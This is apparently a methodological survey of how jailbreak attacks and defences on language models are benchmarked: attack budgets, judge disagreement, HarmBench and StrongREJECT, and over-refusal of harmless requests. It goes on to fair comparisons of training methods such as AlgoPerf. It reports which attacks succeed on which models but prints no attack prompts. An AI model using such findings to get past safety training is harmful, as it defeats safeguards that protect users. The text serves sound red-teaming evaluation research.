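Attacks allowed the same number of responses can still use different amounts of computing power. By Beyer and colleagues' count, GCG with its default settings needs 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the network) to prepare one final prompt. PAIR, another automated attack, can take up to 60 responses from the target but needs only about 60,000 forward passes. The number of responses seems the better measure for a hosted chatbot, whose operator may notice a stream of similar requests, but computing power matters more if the attacker has a copy of the weights.

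Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that changing the budget can reverse the ranking of two attacks. They tested Rewriting and DeepInception on 50 requests to the chatbot Vicuna.

| | Rewriting | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|
| Original budgets (up to 25 responses against 1) | 64% | 32% |
| At most 5 responses each | 16% | 66% |

With 50 requests, the difference between two rates has a standard error of at most about ten points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The smaller budget also cut Rewriting from five separate searches to one, which may have lowered its success rate more than having fewer responses did. DeepInception's result again shows that the formula is unreliable. If every request had the same 32% chance of success, five attempts would have produced a success rate of 85% instead of 66%.

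Repeating a plain request can be a strong baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack and sampled 50 responses to each. At least one response counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attacks scored 88% on the same model with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, and some of the 160 requests were harmless, so the gap between these figures doesn't measure how much the best attack adds. Even so, a paper reporting the best of 50 attempts should include the plain request, repeated 50 times, as a baseline.

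### Old targets and fixed attacks

The same attack can look powerful or useless depending on the target model. These are some of Nguyen and colleagues' results for three models, all scored by the same judge.

| Attack success rate | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| GCG | 18% | 34% | 28% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 64% | 46% |
| PAP | 22% | 100% | 36% |

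AutoDAN's success rate is 64 percentage points higher on Vicuna than on Llama 2, so a paper that tested AutoDAN on Vicuna and copied its baseline from a Llama 2 test would show a false improvement of that size. Vicuna also gave harmful answers to a quarter of the requests with no attack, so part of every attack's success rate on Vicuna is not due to the attack.

Attacks usually look more effective against older models because developers can train later versions to resist methods that are already public. Age is only a rough guide, though, since Llama 2 also dates from 2023 and resists better in this table than the newer Qwen3. It is safer to test both attacks on the same version of the same model, preferably a current one. This can be difficult with hosted models because their developers may update them without notice.

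Conversely, a weak attack makes a defence look strong. Mazeika and colleagues used adversarial training to make a model called R2D2 resist GCG. GCG then succeeded on only 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B. But over a wider range of attacks, R2D2 had a higher average attack success rate than both Llama models, so it ranked third of the three instead of first. The training had helped less against attacks that work differently from GCG, including PAIR.

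A fixed list of attack prompts is an even easier test, since nobody has adapted it to the defence. An attacker who knows about the defence can look for prompts that get around it. Testing a defence against an attack tuned to beat it is like comparing a new method with a tuned baseline. Without such an attack, a low attack success rate may only mean that the attack was weak.

### HarmBench and StrongREJECT

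Two projects from 2024 tried to give the field a common procedure. Mazeika and colleagues found that earlier papers used at least nine different evaluation set-ups and had few attacks in common. Their benchmark, HarmBench, has 510 harmful requests, 100 for development and 410 for the final test. It fixes the response length at 512 tokens, has the target model always output its most likely next token, and supplies a judge, a version of Llama 2 13B that the team trained for the purpose. The judge counts a response as harmful if the target model attempted the request, even badly.

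HarmBench ran 18 attacks against 33 models and defences, repeating much of the published work under common conditions. The earlier papers overlapped so little that there was no single published ranking to confirm or overturn. No attack worked well on every model, and no model resisted every attack. The results contradicted an earlier finding that larger models are harder to attack. Size made no difference to robustness within a model family, but robustness varied widely between families.

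Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, were more concerned with exaggerated claims. One paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4, but when they tried the attack again, the answers were mostly empty or incoherent. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests with answers that a person can check, and its judge scores each response from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

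Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings range from 0 to 1, so a vague or garbled answer scores close to zero even if the model did not refuse.

To test the judge, five paid annotators labelled 1,361 responses, covering 17 attacks. The bias in the table is the average difference between a judge's score and the human score. The rank correlation measures how well each judge reproduces the human ranking of the attacks.

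| Judge | Bias | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a general harmfulness prompt | +0.208 | 0.16 |
| HarmBench | +0.013 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, scoring instructions | +0.012 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained model | −0.023 | 0.90 |

Searching for refusal phrases, a common method in early papers, tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order. The HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges both did well, but HarmBench's criterion suits a developer checking whether safety training still holds, while StrongREJECT's suits someone worried about how much an attacker gains. StrongREJECT can also rate a model as safe because the model lacks the ability to help, a problem that affects comparisons between base models too.

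Neither project settled how to compare attacks and defences. HarmBench standardizes the test but not the compute each attack uses, and GCG needed about 20 minutes of computing for a single prompt. Beyer and colleagues object that testing a model by always choosing its most likely token is unrealistic, because chatbots normally sample their answers. A model that refuses in such a test may comply when its answers are sampled. They also found that HarmBench's code often let through inputs that no user could type. Many researchers still write their own test code, partly because the shared tools are hard to adapt.

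### When judges disagree

Nguyen and colleagues used three judges to score the responses from eight attacks. One family of attacks had a success rate of 96.0% when the judge was a search for refusal phrases, 62.7% when it was a trained classifier, and 2.7% when it was a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions. That family ranked first with the first two judges and last with the third. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 only restated the request. No judge was always the strictest, since DeepInception's success rate was 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the language model.

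*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) compared six widely used judges with human labels. Five of the judges need a separate language model to run them, and Mu used the same one for all five. The sixth, HarmBench, has its own model. On the first dataset, of 400 responses, JADES agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5% and HarmBench 88.3%. JailbreakBench had the lowest F1 score, a measure that combines missed jailbreaks and false alarms, at 81.2%, compared with 92.5% for JADES.

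The second dataset has 330 responses and no outright refusals, so it is harder to judge. People labelled 73 of them as successful attacks. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Mu reports.

| Judge | Counted as successes | Correct | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 77 | 67 | 10 | 6 |
| StrongREJECT | 80 | 65 | 15 | 8 |
| JailbreakBench | 85 | 55 | 30 | 18 |

The three success rates are 23%, 24% and 26%, close to the human figure of 22%. More than a third of the successes JailbreakBench reports are false alarms, but the successes it misses partly offset them. These errors might not offset each other with another attack, so a judge that gets the overall rate right can still rank attacks wrongly.

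Each dataset comes from the team behind one of the six judges, which could favour that judge. JADES also came first on a rival team's dataset, so its lead is probably not due to this bias alone. The responses come from older models such as Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-4o mini, and the judges may do worse on responses from newer models.

False alarms add up over repeated attempts. JADES wrongly flagged 3.9% of the unsuccessful responses in the second dataset. If those errors were independent, an attack that never worked would appear to succeed on 86% of requests after 50 attempts at each (1 − 0.961⁵⁰). Many failed attempts are plain refusals, which are easier to judge, so the real figure should be lower, but the bias always favours the attack with more attempts.

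*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this bias in a study with 6,642 human labels. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that relies on very many attempts, had the highest success rate. After the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that were actually harmful, Best-of-N had the lowest. This correction lowers the success rate too much if the judge flagged several responses to a request, because the attack succeeds if even one of them is harmful. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per request.

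The same study reports that judges did little better than guessing, which seems to contradict Mu and Souly and colleagues. Much of the gap probably arises because the researchers labelled only responses that StrongREJECT's judge had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals. The result is a good reason to be cautious about judges' ratings of borderline responses, but it doesn't mean that judges are right only half the time in an ordinary evaluation.

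A judge can also favour one model over another. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected success rate as

E[ASR] = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Working backwards from their results, the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on one model, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the other. The measured rates are then 60% and 46%, a 14-point gap between equally safe models.

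Beyer and colleagues applied the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges to 5.3 million responses from 25 models under ten attacks. StrongREJECT consistently gave lower success rates, as its stricter definition would suggest, but the gap varied, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. The choice of judge can therefore probably change rankings in practice.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The rates must measure the same kind of quantity, which rules out comparing the success rate for one attempt with the rate for 392. The measurements must also be valid, which depends on the requests and the judge. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that this diagnosis is qualitative and doesn't measure how much evidence a comparison lacks. That is fair, but the conditions are enough to reject many comparisons.

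### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero and is useless. Tests of defences therefore also need to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. XSTest, the most common test for this, has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about stabbing a balloon. Beyer and colleagues found that many papers on defences report only general ability, which can stay high in a model that refuses too much. For example, R2D2's developers tested its conversational ability, on which it scored 6.0 and a comparable model scored 6.5.

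Suppose defence A lets through 10% of attacks and refuses 20% of harmless requests, while defence B lets through 15% and refuses 2%. If B's developers made it stricter until it also refused 20% of harmless requests, it might let through fewer attacks than A, so a fair comparison requires equal refusal rates. If nobody can adjust the strictness, one defence is clearly better only if it does better on both tests.

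OpenAI made such a claim for its o1 model. Beyer and colleagues checked it against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the public test results. They estimated the first and last rows from a chart.

| | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests resisted, automated judge | 87.5% | 78.9% | 0.004 |
| Harmful requests resisted, human judges | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |
| Harmless requests answered | 92.8% | 88.8% | 0.12 |

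The automated judge rated o1 clearly safer than Claude, but most of that lead disappeared when people judged the responses, because the judge had underrated Claude's safety more than o1's. The difference on harmless requests could also be due to chance. The public tests therefore don't show that o1 is better on either measure, though Beyer and colleagues accept OpenAI's overall conclusion because the company also ran larger internal tests.

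## Rules for a fair comparison and what they cost

Researchers have proposed several sets of rules for comparing trained models fairly. Some hold the training recipe constant, others hold the tuning budget constant, and one only requires teams to report their existing runs more fully. Their costs vary widely, so the rules a laboratory can follow often depend on its budget.

### Recommendations for a shared recipe

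Narang and colleagues ended their study of Transformer changes with four recommendations:

1. Try the change in several unrelated codebases.
2. Test it on a wide range of tasks.
3. Keep the hyperparameters fixed as far as possible, or measure how well the change holds up when they vary.
4. Report the mean and standard deviation over several runs, or at least avoid picking the best one.

Testing a design in several codebases would expose designs that work only in the one where their inventors developed them. Narang and colleagues did not follow this rule themselves, since they ran all their tests in one codebase. But their results do show why a design should also be tested on a range of tasks. Transparent attention, which adds weighted connections between layers, scored 26.80 on English-to-German translation, slightly above the baseline's 26.62, but its score of 54.31 on the SuperGLUE language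 tasks was more than 17 points below the baseline.

Zhao and colleagues also recommended measuring the noise floor by training the baseline with several seeds, testing changes to attention on real tasks as well as on loss, and repeating promising results in a larger model with the same recipe. They put the smallest believable gain at about half a percentage point for the average of their 12 tasks at 1.2 billion parameters, so a team using other tests has to measure its own noise floor.

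These rules remove differences in recipe and make luck easier to spot. They help less when a shared recipe suits the baseline better than the new method. Only the second half of the third recommendation addresses that problem, and Narang and colleagues tried it on a single method, the Universal Transformer.

### AlgoPerf and equal tuning budgets

AlgoPerf, a competition for training algorithms run by the benchmarking group MLCommons, fixes the amount of tuning and lets each side supply its own settings. Its founding paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, argues that the usual system has a conflict of interest because the researchers who introduce an algorithm also provide the main evidence for it and control the baselines. Even honest researchers can pick a learning rate schedule that suits their own method without knowing that it hurts the baseline. Careless experiments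 also take the least work and tend to produce the most impressive results.

Giving both sides the same number of trials does not solve this. The AlgoPerf team tuned AdamW on eight tasks, using a broad search space and a narrower one inside it. With 20 trials, the narrow space gave better results on all eight tasks. ResNet-50's error on ImageNet was 23.3% with the narrow space and 24.3% with the broad one, so an unlucky choice of range could raise a baseline's error by one percentage point.

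Comparisons also depend on whether each method was tuned for accuracy or speed. The same team trained ResNet-50 with AdamW for 186,666 steps and for 233,333 steps, with 20 seeds each, and got median errors of 22.7% and 22.6%. If a published baseline used the longer schedule to get the best accuracy, a rival tuned for speed could appear 1.25 times as fast without a better algorithm.

In AlgoPerf, each task therefore has a fixed model, dataset and target score, and an entry's result is the time it takes to reach the target on a machine with eight NVIDIA V100 processors. Entrants may change the optimizer, the schedule, the strength of regularization and the order of the data, but they may not change the model or add new augmentation. There are two divisions:

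- With external tuning, the entrant supplies one search space for all the tasks. The original rules give each entry 20 trials per task and count the fastest. The organizers repeat this five times and take the median.
- With self-tuning, the algorithm has to find its own settings, and any time it spends doing so counts as training time. The time limit is three times as long.

Requiring the same search space for every task is demanding. When the AlgoPerf team sampled 100 settings for each of four optimizers, each setting had at least one task on which it was at least 16.9% worse than the best setting.

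For each task, let r be the entry's time divided by the fastest entry's time. The scoring rule then amounts to giving the entry

(4 − r) / 3

or zero if r is above 4 or the entry misses the target. The final score is the average over all tasks. An entry that is fastest on half the tasks, takes twice as long as the fastest on a quarter and fails on the rest scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2/3 = 0.67. Entries also have to handle slightly altered versions of some tasks, for example with a different activation function, or they lose credit for the original task.

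### The first AlgoPerf competition

Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, report the results for 18 entries from ten teams. The competition used five trials per study instead of 20. Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer like Muon, won the external tuning division, cutting training time by about 28% on average compared with a carefully tuned NAdamW. This is a 1.4-fold speedup, about the most that Wen and colleagues found for matrix-based optimizers in smaller language models. The Shampoo figure includes the extra time each step takes, which makes it more convincing.

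Results on individual tasks differed widely from the average. Distributed Shampoo took less than half the baseline's time on an image transformer but saved only about 5% on one of the speech tasks. It was the fastest entry on just two of the eight tasks, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest. Schedule Free AdamW, a version of AdamW, won the self-tuning division. It was about 8% faster than the baseline and was the only entry in that division to beat it.

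Running the competition also showed how hard it is to make two implementations of the same model equivalent. Entrants could use the software frameworks JAX or PyTorch, which by default calculate the GELU activation function and set initial weights differently. The two differed in speed by up to 60% before the organizers improved the code, and most differences are now within 12%. A lead of a few percent between entries written in different frameworks is therefore weak evidence that the leading method is better.

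AlgoPerf takes control of the baseline away from the inventor, which careful reporting cannot do. But five tuning trials favour algorithms that are easy to tune, and a laboratory that can run 100 might prefer a different one. Because scoring is relative, one entry can also affect the scores of others. On a chemistry task, one entry was so fast that several competitors took more than four times as long and therefore received no credit for reaching the target.

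### Reporting scores for every tuning budget

Instead of choosing one budget, a paper can show how the comparison changes with the budget. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to do this with the trials that researchers have already run. Suppose a team has tried N random settings and sorted the scores from lowest to highest, v₁ to v_N. The expected best score from n trials is estimated as

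Σⱼ vⱼ × [(j/N)ⁿ − ((j−1)/N)ⁿ]

The term in square brackets is the chance that vⱼ is the highest of n scores drawn from the list with replacement.

That last condition causes a problem. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate is too low on average, because repeated draws make a small set of trials look even smaller. Their alternative averages over all sets of n different trials:

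Σⱼ vⱼ × C(j−1, n−1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An invented example shows the difference. A steady method scores 70, 71, 72 and 73 in four trials, and an erratic one scores 60, 64, 70 and 78.

| Trials allowed | Steady, first formula | Erratic, first formula | Steady, corrected | Erratic, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5 | 68.0 | 71.5 | 68.0 |
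| 2 | 72.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.0 |
| 3 | 72.4 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 76.0 |
| 4 | 72.6 | 75.1 | 73.0 | 78.0 |

The steady method is better for someone who can run only one trial, and the erratic method is better for someone who can run three. With two trials, the formulas rank them differently. The bias disadvantages the erratic method more because its best score is much higher than its other scores.

Both effects occur with real models. Dodge and colleagues compared how well logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and a convolutional network judged the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than ten trials, and the network did with more. In a simulation based on real document classifiers, Tang and colleagues found that the first formula ranked the two models in the wrong order when the budget was close to the 25 trials in the sample.

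The corrected formula is right on average but can still be far off in any one case. In the last row of the table, its estimate is the best score observed, which may have been due to luck. Confidence intervals don't solve this, because with 50 trials in the sample, the 95% interval from the usual resampling method covered the true value only about 70% of the time at a budget of 20. It is safer to run many more trials than the largest budget in the graph.

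This kind of report takes almost nothing to produce, yet when Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 language processing conference, none included everything on their list of recommended details. The report's main limitation is that every curve depends on the search space. A badly chosen range lowers the baseline's whole curve, and readers can't tell from the graph that this has happened.

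### Fixing the recipe to compare data

The same approach works when researchers want to compare datasets. In *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for datasets of images and text, participants choose the training data and the organizers fix the model and hyperparameters, so a participant can't score higher by using a better learning rate instead of better data.

The organizers checked whether their choice of model affected the results. They replaced the standard transformer with a ConvNeXt that needs the same amount of computation, then re-ranked several data-filtering methods. The ranking on ImageNet stayed the same, and the rankings by average score on 38 datasets had a correlation of 0.87. They also trained small models for ten times as many steps and report a positive correlation with the original results, which is a weaker finding. Problems seem most likely with longer training, since a small,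 clean dataset may do well in a short run but need more regularization in a long one.

### The cost in computing time

Zhao and colleagues trained each 1.2-billion-parameter model in about 16 hours on one node, a machine with eight processors. Multiplying that time by the number of training runs gives the computing time that a stricter version of their study would need.

| Design | Training runs | Node-hours |
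|---|---|---|
| 20 configurations, one run each | 20 | 320 |
| Three seeds for each | 60 | 960 |
| Three seeds at each of five learning rates | 300 | 4,800 |

The last design would occupy one node for 200 days. At an assumed rental price of $20 an hour per node, the three designs would cost $6,400, $19,200 and $96,000.

The full design takes much more compute with larger models. Zhao and colleagues report that a run with a 3-billion-parameter model takes about three days on two nodes, or 144 node-hours. At that rate, the full design would take 43,200 node-hours. They also say that testing all 20 configurations at that size would take only about 2.5 times as much compute as at the smaller size, which would put the full design at 12,000 node-hours. The estimates may differ because the three-day figure describes longer runs, but either total is more compute than most university groups have.

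Even companies have limited compute. Zhao and colleagues at Tencent say that running two extra seeds for each of four promising changes would have exceeded their budget, since the eight runs would have taken 128 node-hours. Scoring the AlgoPerf competition took about 49,240 hours on eight-processor machines, or more than five and a half years on a single machine. Kasimbeg and colleagues suggest repeating each study three times instead of five, which would save 40%, and dropping the altered tasks.

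Researchers can cut the total from 300 runs to 160 runs (2,560 node-hours) by not running every seed at every learning rate. They could try the five rates with one seed, pick the best rate for each configuration, and train at that rate with three new seeds, in case the first run was lucky.

Most papers also compare far fewer than 20 configurations. With this two-stage design, one new method and one baseline need only 16 runs, or 256 node-hours. That is less than Zhao and colleagues used for their main comparison, so a broad survey has a better excuse for skipping tuning because of the compute it takes than a paper that makes one central claim.

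### When a smaller test is enough

Testing smaller models saves computing time, but how well this works depends on the question. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the effects kept the same direction from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters, but the ranking of the seven successful changes shifted. QK-Norm combined with GeGLU rose from seventh place to first, while Softpick fell from first to sixth. The rank correlation between the two sizes was −0.27, which, with so few single runs, is consistent with no relationship.

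AlgoPerf offers similar evidence. Its organizers had planned to screen entries with a set of tasks that needed less compute. When they scored the competition on that set alone, they could still identify weak entries, but other rankings changed substantially.

Small tests therefore seem good enough to discard methods that do clear harm and to confirm effects much larger than the noise floor. They are a poor basis for choosing between two good methods. They also can't show that a method will train stably at a larger size, as HybridNorm's failure demonstrated. If a claim concerns large models, testing at three or four sizes and reporting the trend is better than using the whole budget on many seeds at one small size.

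For safety methods, a small model may also seem safe only because it lacks ability, as Llama-2-7B probably did with coded requests.

### A fair test of a safety fine-tuning method

Suppose a team has invented a fine-tuning method that it claims makes models safer than DPO does. A fair test could follow these steps:

1. Write down the claim before testing, for example that the new method gives a lower attack success rate than DPO when both refuse the same share of harmless requests.
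2. Start both methods from the same base model, after the same supervised fine-tuning. Repeat the test with a model from another family.
3. Train both on the same prompts and answers. If the new method writes its own training answers, add a run that trains DPO on those answers, to separate the effect of the data from that of the method.
4. Give both the same total compute, counting any reward model and the generation of training answers.
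5. Give each method 20 tuning trials, and ask someone experienced with DPO to choose its search space. Select settings by the same criterion as the final comparison, since *OpenUnlearning* showed how a different one can penalize some methods.
6. Train the chosen settings again with five new seeds, at three strengths of safety training.
7. Test every model on requests that played no part in the tuning, with the same attacks, number of attempts, response length and judge. Adapt the attacks to each model separately, and have people check a sample of the judge's decisions for both methods.

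The three strengths in step 6 make it possible to match refusal rates. The invented results below are for DPO at two of those strengths and the new method at one.

| | Harmless requests refused | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, weaker safety training | 2% | 14% |
| DPO, stronger safety training | 8% | 8% |
| New method | 6% | 9% |

The new method's attack success rate is five points lower than that of the weaker version of DPO, but it refuses three times as many harmless requests. At a refusal rate of 6%, a straight line between the two DPO results gives an attack success rate of 10%, one point higher than the new method's. The line is only an approximation, so to confirm this difference, the team should train another DPO model that refuses about 6% of harmless requests.

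A one-point lead is also hard to measure. With HarmBench's 410 test requests and a success rate near 10%, each measurement has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the difference between two independent measurements has a standard error of about 2.1 points. Testing both methods on the same requests usually reduces the error in the difference, but extra seeds can't make up for having too few requests. With independent measurements, reducing the standard error of the difference to half a point would take about 7,200 requests per method.

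The design needs 40 tuning runs and 30 final runs for each base model. If each run takes two hours on one node, that is 140 node-hours, less than it takes to pretrain nine of the models in the study by Zhao and colleagues. Fine-tuning takes less compute because the base model's developer has already done most of the training.

Testing may take more compute than training. If GCG's 20 minutes per prompt means 20 minutes on one processor, attacking 30 models with 410 requests takes 4,100 processor-hours, or about 510 node-hours. A team with limited compute could use GCG on one model per method and faster attacks on the rest, as long as it makes the same cuts for both methods.

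### Does a frozen recipe go out of date?

The main objection to fixed rules is that a recipe that was standard when a benchmark began may be obsolete a few years later, and methods can succeed by fitting the benchmark's settings. A benchmark that still used ResNet-50's 2015 recipe might reward changes that newer recipes make nearly worthless. AlgoPerf's designers recognize a version of this problem when they point out that Adam should be expected to work well on architectures whose inventors trained them with Adam.

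The objection is strongest against fixed numbers, such as a learning rate of 0.0003 for every method. A benchmark can avoid much of it by fixing the search procedure and budget instead, which lets both sides use newer settings. The tasks still become outdated, but the organizers can replace them from time to time and rerun the baseline and the best earlier methods. AlgoPerf's designers suggest doing this when the hardware changes. Scores from different editions would not be comparable, but the reruns would show whether earlier winners are still the best methods.

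Fitting a method to the benchmark is harder to prevent. AlgoPerf draws its altered tasks at random after entries close, so nobody can tune for them precisely. In the first competition, leaving these tasks out of the scoring would have made only two entries swap places in the ranking. The altered tasks may still have discouraged methods that work only on the known tasks, but Kasimbeg and colleagues would rather put the effort into one or two new tasks, such as language modelling, which would also keep the benchmark closer to current practice.

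Safety tests probably go out of date faster than architecture tests, because published attacks tend to work less well on newer models. Organizers could keep the same harmless requests and the same judge for several years while adding new attacks each year. They would also need to run the new attacks on older models. Otherwise, a newer defence could look worse only because it faced a harder test.
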